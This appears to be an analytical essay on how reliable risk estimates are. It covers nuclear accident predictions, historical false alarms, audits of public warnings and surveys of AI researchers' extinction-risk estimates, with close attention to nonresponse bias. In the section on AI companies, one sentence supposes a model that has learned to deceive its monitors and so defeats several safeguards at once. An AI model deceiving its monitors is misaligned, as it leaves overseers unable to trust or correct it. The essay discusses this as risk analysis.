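Raju asked how likely it is that the true accident rate is as low as the industry's predictions. The calculation starts with no preference among possible rates and then updates on the number of accidents. It treats accidents as independent, which is plainly wrong for the three Fukushima reactors. But even if Fukushima is counted as one accident, for a total of six, the probability that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower is about 4 in a trillion trillion. At that rate, the expected number of accidents over the whole record is only about 0.0015. Raju adds that the industry's behavior in disputes over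 accident liability suggests that it doesn't trust its predictions either.

A more serious objection is that the manufacturers' predictions are for new designs, while the accidents happened in older ones. None of the eight damaged reactors was an EPR or an AP1000. Raju found that the predictions conflict with the accident record even if safety is assumed to improve exponentially over time. That answers the objection for the industry as a whole, but a particular design could still be much safer than its predecessors, and it will take a very long time to find out whether it is.

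The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk assessments in its own decisions, and after Fukushima it set out to answer critics who compared those assessments with the number of accidents that had occurred. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, object that the worldwide accident rate treats all reactors as interchangeable. Among US plants alone, assessed risks differ more than tenfold, and operators have made many changes since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Also, with only one US accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, the true US rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

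The median assessment of US plants, 1 in 20,000, falls inside that range. If it were exactly right, the chance of at least one accident in the US record would have been about 17%, so Three Mile Island does not refute it. At the same rate, however, fewer than one accident would be expected worldwide, but six or eight happened. Either American plants are safer than the rest, or the assessments are too low, or both.

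So the underestimate is enormous for the manufacturers' figures and modest, perhaps absent, for the figures American regulators use. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that published uncertainty ranges usually leave out errors in the models, and that analysts typically don't put a number on "unknown unknowns". Leaving out an unknown way to fail has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

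### Hazards that experts overestimated

Reactor specialists have also overestimated hazards. Early risk assessments relied on expert judgment for the frequency of the faults that start an accident sequence, and Siu and colleagues note that these estimates were higher than later statistics. Assessments from the mid-1990s implied a 1-in-100 chance each year of core damage somewhere in a fleet of 100 US reactors, while more recent ones imply about 1 in 200. The NRC attributes the fall partly to safer plants and partly to better models, so the earlier figure may have been partly an overestimate. A model that overestimates the frequency of every fault it includes can still underestimate the total risk if it omits an accident sequence that contributes much of that risk.

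The clearest overestimates concern disease. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, recounts the American swine flu scare of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had seen new strains appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as epidemics in the next, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. Popular theories about influenza cycles also suggested that another epidemic was due.

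President Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the program.

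There had been reasons for doubt. A member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the minutes suggest that those at the meeting never really discussed this. In England, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The scientists running the American program knew of this result and went ahead. According to one later account, the organizers of the congressional hearings kept dissenters out, which would have made the experts look more united than they were.

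The US Department of Agriculture made a similar mistake in 1971. It expected southern corn leaf blight to return and destroy a large part of the harvest, and decided that farmers should plant more corn. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

Neither case proves that the experts' probabilities were too high. An adviser who gave swine flu only a 20% chance of returning could still have wanted the vaccine because the possible death toll was so large. Hansen and Tickner think that mass vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision, even with hindsight. The advisers' confidence is easier to fault than their decision, because they had only a handful of past epidemics to generalize from and gave little weight to the British experiment.

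### Two audits of public warnings

Anyone can pick single cases to suit an argument, so some researchers have tried to examine warnings as a group. Hansen and Tickner did this in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, in 2001, covered only hazards that people had ignored for too long. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

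Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. Much of the list came from books by critics of environmental and health regulation. They compared each case with current science, using international expert panels where possible and national agencies or journal articles otherwise. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

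| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, corn blight, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation. The 28 real risks include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. These real risks were on a list of supposed false alarms, which shows that people who dismiss warnings also make many mistakes.

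The ratio of 4 in 88 is still a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner were studying whether precaution leads to needless regulation, so they excluded alarms that regulators ignored, including the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies did not support. A measure of how often people raise false alarms should count that claim as an error whether or not a government acted on it. Of the cases classed as either real or false, 13% were false. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise that share to 35%.

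The verdicts are disputed. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) responded to an earlier version of the analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that the analysis labeled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and took assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real under such criteria, which might explain why the analysis found so few false alarms.

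The standard of proof also favors warnings, because it is hard to show that a substance does no harm. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category of "probably not carcinogenic". A mistaken warning about a chemical can therefore remain classed as undecided for decades.

According to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined warnings from 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, including those over fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took the list from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, not from critics of regulation. Using about 30 more years of research, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

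In this sample, 58% of the warnings were true, though with so few cases the statistical uncertainty runs from about 41% to 74%. The sample also leaves out warnings that never became public controversies, which may have been true more or less often. The book's favorable review is not an independent check, because the magazine that ran it belongs to the institute whose press published the book.

The two audits show how much the standard of proof matters. The Resources review describes the cranberry scare of 1959, over berries treated with a supposedly carcinogenic herbicide, as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner classify it as undecided.

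Mazur also looked for signs that could have identified the true warnings at the time, and the best was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or advocates had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be true than others.

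Mazur's signs fail in important cases. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her warning also came soon after the cranberry scare and the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that was dangerous. For both reasons, a reader applying Mazur's signs would have been skeptical of one of the most influential environmental warnings of the century.

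Epidemiologists disagree about how often their field mistakes harmless things for hazards. In 2008 Paolo Boffetta and colleagues argued that the field is especially prone to such false positives, perhaps partly because researchers overstate new findings that they believe may improve public health. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replies that Boffetta and colleagues gave few examples to support such a serious charge, and that the same research practices can also hide real hazards.

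### Why low estimates get caught more often

Investigators usually examine a builder's risk estimate only after a disaster, which can make builders look more optimistic than they were. Suppose that 1,000 projects each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, and that every builder estimates this correctly. On average, one project fails. Investigators then study that project, and its builder's estimate looks far too low. A historian who read only the investigators' reports would wrongly conclude that builders always underestimate risk.

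This weakens the engineering record, but the record is still useful evidence. Raju's count includes the years in which reactors ran safely, and Cross and Vesely used historical launch records, which include successes as well as failures. Feynman could cite 2,900 earlier rocket flights and erosion that engineers had seen before the accident. This evidence would have counted against the estimate of 1 in 100,000 even if Challenger had landed safely. The choice of industries is still biased, since people study rockets and reactors closely partly because of their famous accidents.

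Very low estimates are also much easier to refute than moderate ones. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss within the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, so one accident was enough to discredit the figure. But if someone gives AI a 10% chance of causing an extinction-level outcome by 2100 and none occurs, the estimate will look as reasonable as it did before, because it gave that result a 90% chance. Showing that such estimates run high would take many similar forecasts, as with the swine flu scare. History would therefore contain more proven underestimates than proven overestimates even if both mistakes were equally common.

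### AI companies as builders, safety researchers as outsiders

AI companies build the systems whose risks they are estimating, so the engineering record gives some reason to suspect that their estimates are too low. It is a much weaker guide to the size of the error. NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was about 1,500 times too low, but an error that large is possible only when the estimate is very small. The leaders of several AI companies have given figures of about 10% to 25%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, an estimate of 10% can be at most ten times too low, though it can be a thousand times too high.

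Correcting the odds instead of the probability doesn't solve the problem. The Shuttle engineers' odds were too low by a factor of about 1.5 over the whole program, and correcting for the same error would raise an AI estimate of 10% to about 14%. Correcting for management's error would raise it to more than 99%. Choosing between these corrections means deciding whether an AI executive who says 10% is more like a Shuttle engineer or a Shuttle manager. Judging by the estimate alone, the executive seems more like an engineer, because NASA's managers claimed there was almost no danger.

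The managers are a better comparison for a company that calls the risk from a new AI model negligible because several safeguards would all have to fail. As at Fukushima, multiplying the separate failure rates gives a misleadingly small number if a single cause could defeat all the safeguards, such as a model that has learned to deceive its monitors. Earlier releases without a catastrophe would also offer limited reassurance, particularly if some had produced behavior that, like the erosion of the rings, nobody expected or understood.

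AI safety researchers who work outside the companies are closer to the people in Mazur's study. More than half of the warnings in that study were valid, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a warning because worried people raised it, though we shouldn't assume that such people are usually right. Mazur's signs are mixed for AI, because some warnings come from scientists who publish experiments and others from campaigners, and they come at a time when worries about technology are already common. If hype is as uninformative about AI as it was about pesticides, the accusation that Anthropic uses fear as marketing has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

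A warning can also be valid even if the estimate attached to it is far too high. Mazur judged whether a hazard existed, so a campaigner who said that a chemical would kill a million people could count as right if it killed a thousand. Similarly, AI could prove dangerous, and the general warning valid, even if the risk of extinction was far below 10%. The hazards in the study were mostly products already in use, whose effects scientists could measure, whereas the debate about extinction concerns systems that don't yet exist. In that respect, estimates of extinction risk are more like the swine flu forecast, which also relied on theory and a few loosely similar precedents.

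Safety researchers inside AI companies do not fit neatly into either group. They may be most like the working engineers at NASA, who knew the technology better than their managers did and were far more worried about it. Those engineers were roughly right about the Shuttle program as a whole and probably too optimistic about its early flights. But they had already seen how their machines failed. By the time of Feynman's inquiry, the Shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures, and anyone estimating the chance of another could start from that record.

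## Surveys of AI researchers and the people who did not answer

Unlike NASA's engineers, who could start from a record of failures, AI researchers have no record of extinction-level outcomes, so surveys collect their judgments instead. The best known survey is ESPAI, and the much-quoted median of 5% comes from its 2023 wave. About 15% of the researchers on its mailing list answered, so whether 5% describes AI researchers in general depends on what the other 85% would have said.

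### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded.

The organizers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers. The organizers sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, offering the money had substantially raised the response rate. In theory payment also reduces bias, because someone who answers for $50 doesn't need a strong opinion to motivate them.

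Every respondent saw a question about extremely bad outcomes. Each also saw one of three questions about extinction-level outcomes, chosen at random.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes one | 661 | 10% | 51% |
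| AI advances cause one within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The first question asked people to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 38% is therefore a share of the people who answered under that assumption.

The question about losing control of AI got a median estimate twice as high as the question about AI causing an extinction-level outcome in any way. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference in wording seems to have caused the gap.

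The choice between median and mean matters even more. The median answer to the second question in the table was 5%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2%. A few extra worried respondents would raise the mean much more than the median.

The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In 2022, 738 authors from two conferences responded, a rate of 17%, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That share fell by ten points in 2023. The survey added four venues that year, but this probably didn't cause the drop, because respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. The drop is also weak evidence against the idea that the survey's growing fame was attracting worried people,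 since that should have raised the share.

A different team, led by Baobao Zhang, put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences in 2019. About 20% of them took part, and their median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. The gap between 2% and 5% could be due to who answered, the year, or differences between the two questionnaires.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they had not appeared by early December 2026. The latest ESPAI figures are therefore three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which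 suggests unease about the pace. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different to measure a change, and neither answer is a probability of catastrophe.

### The arithmetic of nonresponse

Nonresponse bias depends on how many people did not respond and on how far their views differ from those of the people who did:

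respondents' figure − everyone's figure = (share not responding) × (respondents' figure − nonrespondents' figure)

The error from nonresponse equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap between respondents' and nonrespondents' figures, because the figure for everyone is a weighted average of the two. This works for means and for percentages of people, but not for medians. Suppose 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes, but only 28% of nonrespondents would have done so. If 85% of people did not respond, the true share is 29.5%, and the survey overstates it by 8.5 percentage points. If only 30% had not responded, the same gap would have caused an error of three points.

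A survey provides every number in the formula except the nonrespondents' figure. Without an assumption about that figure, the 2023 results show only that between about 6% and 91% of the people who received the survey would put at least 10% on extremely bad outcomes. Respondents who did so were 38% of the 15% who answered, or about 6% of all recipients. The true share is 6% if no nonrespondents agreed with them and 91% if all nonrespondents did. Random sampling error, which newspapers report for opinion polls, is less than two points either way.

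The median is even less certain. More than half of the researchers didn't answer, so the true median could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%.

AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate as typical or high for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In the comments under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), by ESPAI lead Katja Grace, a commenter called lilly pointed out that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. Lilly is right that a typical response rate doesn't make the respondents representative. A low rate makes bias possible, but the size of the bias also depends on how much the views of respondents and non-respondents differ.

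In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how large the effect could plausibly be. He rounded the reported share to 40% and supposed that concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. The odds of concern would then be three times as high among respondents as among everyone surveyed. Dividing the reported odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, by three gives 0.22, which is a true share of about 18% (Christiano rounded it to 20%). With an overall response rate of 15%, about 33% of concerned researchers would have answered, compared with 11% of the others.

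Christiano considered a threefold effect implausibly large, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. He also argued that many things influence whether a busy person answers an email, and they can't all have large, independent effects (statisticians call this the piranha problem). Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5-fold, and he expected the effect of opinions to be about that size, in either direction. The true share would then be between 31% and 50%.

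An effect that small could still change the headline median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others, they are a minority of all researchers and the true median is below 5%. At Christiano's ratio of 1.5, the true median would be the 40th-percentile answer, which was a little less than 5%. So a modest bias would probably lower the median slightly, and only a much stronger one would make it tiny.

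### Checks on who answered

Since the nonrespondents' opinions were missing, AI Impacts looked for indirect evidence about them. For one check, it took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up each person's gender, region, employer, citations and the year they started a PhD, guessing where public information was incomplete. The table combines the results with the opinions of respondents in each category.

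| Group | Participation | Opinions of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median of 5%, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% overall |
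| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median of 10% among those who studied there, compared with 5% for Europe and North America |

Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she suspected junior people would be more likely to reply, and she seems to have been right. This made little difference, though, because highly cited respondents gave similar answers to everyone else. Estimates fell more clearly with experience, and 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Having too few respondents from Asia probably made the survey's estimates slightly too low.

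Demographic comparisons cannot detect differences of opinion within a group. Suppose two professors have the same age, employer and citation count, but one answers the survey because the future of AI worries her and the other deletes the email because he thinks the subject is silly. A demographic comparison would show no difference between them.

AI Impacts also checked whether people gave up once they saw the questions. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that even if the least concerned people were the ones who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions, the medians would still be 5%. It also argued that if the subject repelled many researchers, more of them would have quit when they reached it.

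That argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who had got that far would receive $50 for finishing. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Most probably left before the third page, where human extinction first came up. Even if all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, including them would lower the 38% only to about 32%. The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey matter much more, and we can learn very little about them from dropout rates.

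AI Impacts also considered whether people recognized the organizers and guessed the survey's topic. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Some invitations had no logo. Response rates for the logo combinations were all 8% or 9% before reminders. Rates varied more across the listed affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense.

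Grace acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation. A well-known logo could also attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics, which would raise the average level of concern without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers under each logo would therefore be a better test than comparing the number of replies. Still, few people seem to have known who was asking, since only four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their written comments.

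### People who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take the survey. A handful of people wrote to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the subject. Nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, so they make up at most about a tenth of the sample. Even if everyone in that tenth put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 38% to about 31%.

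The most informative check is to look at respondents with no such interest. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, the median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the full sample. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. People who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have answered because of a long-held fear of them, so it is very unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5% median.

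But removing worried respondents doesn't correct for skeptics who didn't answer. A researcher like Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and declined because he objected to them, appears in neither group. People who were only vaguely uneasy about AI might also have been somewhat more willing to answer than people who weren't uneasy at all.

It is also unclear what 5% means from someone who has hardly considered the question. Christiano saw this as a much larger complication than nonresponse. He believed typical researchers had not thought seriously about the effects of AI but found a range of bad outcomes plausible. JoshuaBlake, another commenter on Grace's post, suspected many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". AI Impacts replies that people with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally have written 0% or 1%. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that someone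 who wrote 5% could tell it apart from 2%.

People who have thought more about AI give higher estimates, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Two tables in the appendix of the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues contradict each other. One gives the share of each group that gave more than a 10% chance to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the other gives each group's medians.

| | Thought little | Thought a lot |
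|---|---|---|
| More than 10% on extremely good outcomes | 68% | 41% |
| More than 10% on extremely bad outcomes | 34% | 71% |
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 10% | 15% |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group put more than 10% on extremely bad outcomes, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. And if only 41% put more than 10% on extremely good outcomes, the median can't be 15%. The version that the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in October 2025 leaves both tables unchanged.

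The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the 41% and the 71%, and that "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". These corrections would resolve both contradictions. The group sizes also support this explanation. The first table covers 621 people who had thought little and 1,113 who had thought a lot. If its figures were right, those two groups would contain about 1,000 of the roughly 1,025 respondents who put at least 10% on extremely bad outcomes. Only about 25 of the other 970 respondents, or under 3%, would have done so, although most of them had presumably thought a moderate amount. With the two figures swapped back, the share among those 970 is about 37%, which lies between the 34% for people who had thought little and the 41% for those who had thought a lot.

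The swap is an inference that only the original data could confirm. If it is correct, the share of concerned people is seven percentage points higher among those who think a lot about the subject, not double. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, even this smaller difference could arise because concerned people think about the subject more.

### Asking the people who did not reply

The direct way to measure the gap in the formula is to contact nonrespondents and ask them. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this in an earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent four groups of experts a short questionnaire asking when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks it would bring. They then pressed some of the people who had not replied and got three answers.

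Three answers are too few to show much. Even if half the nonrespondents held a different view from the respondents, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did. People who answer after a second or third request may also differ from those who never answer.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take its survey a link where they could quickly explain why. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve did. Two of the twelve said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

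AI Impacts suggests that opinions might explain something like 10% of refusals, though it doubts the true figure is so high. Even at 10%, the effect would be small. If everyone in that tenth would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance would be about 35% instead of 38%. The 10% figure is the weak part of this calculation, because people with no time for a survey may also have no time to explain why they declined, and some of them would have found the time if the subject had worried them more.

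A larger payment could provide a better test. If offering several hundred dollars brought in many more people and their estimates were lower, that would be direct evidence that the original sample was too worried, whereas similar estimates would make the original result look much more reliable. Lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. AI Impacts now lists paying some people much more than $50 as one way to improve the survey.

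### The University College London survey

A larger survey gives a very different impression of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at University College London (UCL) compiled a list of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished. The team analyzed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box.

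The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. It did not ask for the probability of catastrophe. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the team's category for fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%.

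Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share citing existential risk was about the same in universities and industry, and that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The boundary between these categories affects the result. The team put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but put a worry about giving high-stakes decisions to AI that may not share our interests under "alignment and control", which accounted for another 4.0%. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, because some answers fall into more than one category.

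Researchers were also more positive about AI than the public. 9% of them thought that its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 government survey. The researchers came from 92 countries, but the team found no substantial differences between those based in the UK and the rest. We would expect this gap if enthusiasm for AI draws people into the field, but researchers may also be more positive because they know more about the benefits.

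Nonresponse could bias UCL's results even more than ESPAI's. The analyzed responses came from 4.3% of the people invited, so without further assumptions the true share who think the risks outweigh the benefits could be anywhere from 0.4% to 96%. The direction of any bias is uncertain. The survey asked about responsibility, regulation and public engagement as well as risk, which may have appealed to researchers who care about AI's present social effects. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

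### Why a top worry and a probability do not conflict

Researchers can put a 5% chance on human extinction in ESPAI while almost none of them name it as their main worry in the UCL survey, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher might give a 90% chance that AI-generated misinformation will damage elections in the next few years, and a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. That person could easily name misinformation when asked for one worry in the UCL survey and still answer 5% in ESPAI, and both answers would be accurate.

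ESPAI's results fit this pattern. Respondents rated how much concern eleven AI-related problems deserved, and 86% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the eleven. Misinformation also ranked near the top in the UCL survey.

Someone who believes that AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks may also think there is a considerable chance of disaster. In ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents held both views. Similarly, a patient might agree to an operation with a 5% risk of death because it will probably cure them.

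UCL's 3.4% may therefore be evidence that researchers don't take their own probabilities very seriously, but it is not evidence that they consider extinction improbable. Someone who had carefully concluded that AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity would have a strong reason to worry about that above almost everything else. Most ESPAI respondents probably didn't reach their figures that carefully, which agrees with Christiano's reading. The UCL survey also found that about 5% of researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

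### The two teams' criticisms of each other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's framing makes its findings less valuable. They say that the survey treats AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organization behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

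The first complaint is fair if people read the 5% as a forecast by experts in forecasting. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The complaint about other kinds of risk is weaker, because nine of the eleven problems in ESPAI did not involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and respondents could add their own. The organization's focus could have influenced which questions the survey included, but it can't by itself explain why the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject.

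In reply, AI Impacts puts UCL's response rate at 4%, against 15% for ESPAI. The UCL paper reports 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team didn't report any efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to survey. The last objection no longer holds, because the March 2026 paper lists the subject categories and dates the team used and explains that the team selected authors from the list at random.

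ESPAI is the better guide to AI researchers' probability estimates because it asked for probabilities, had a higher response rate and checked who had not responded. UCL's open question is better for finding out which worries researchers raise unprompted. Neither survey could correct for the optimism about AI that may draw people into the field, a weakness that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes in expert surveys. If that optimism extends to safety, the field's typical estimate could be too low even if concerned researchers were the most likely to answer.

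## Estimates compared across groups and organisations

One way to look for bias in the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is to compare it with estimates from groups that formed in other ways. Surveys of those groups have produced medians from well under 1% to 30%, but the questions also differed widely.

### Six groups and five questions

| Group | Date | People | Outcome in the question | Time span | Median |
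|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting tournament | 2022 | 29 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | 1,321 | AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | No limit | 5% |
| AI safety and strategy researchers | 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | No limit | 10% |
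| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | The future is drastically less valuable because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | No limit | 30% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |

The medians broadly rise as the groups get closer to full-time work on AI risk, but the outcomes being estimated also get broader. The tournament counted only extinction, while ESPAI also counted permanent disempowerment. The 2021 question was broader still, since it covered a future drastically worse than it might have been, which could happen without anyone dying. The 2026 question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague that ended humanity would count. One person who answered it thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and put most of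 their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

The deadline in a forecasting question can matter as much as the outcome. Tournament participants estimated the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In ESPAI, though, a 100-year limit did not change the median.

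The two groups also answered more than three years apart, the superforecasters before the release of ChatGPT and the 2026 group after it, so comparing 0.38% with 25% does not separate differences between the groups from changes over time.

The answers behind every median also vary widely. The highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. The 2026 answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

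### The 2026 summit survey

The 25% median comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed. The mean was 34%, well above the median, because nine people gave 70% or more. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the most common range was 20% to 29%.

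Respondents did not all have the same outcome in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. A third asked how much control most people have today over what they do with their time.

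Respondents also gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and 73% answered 2035 or earlier. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist.

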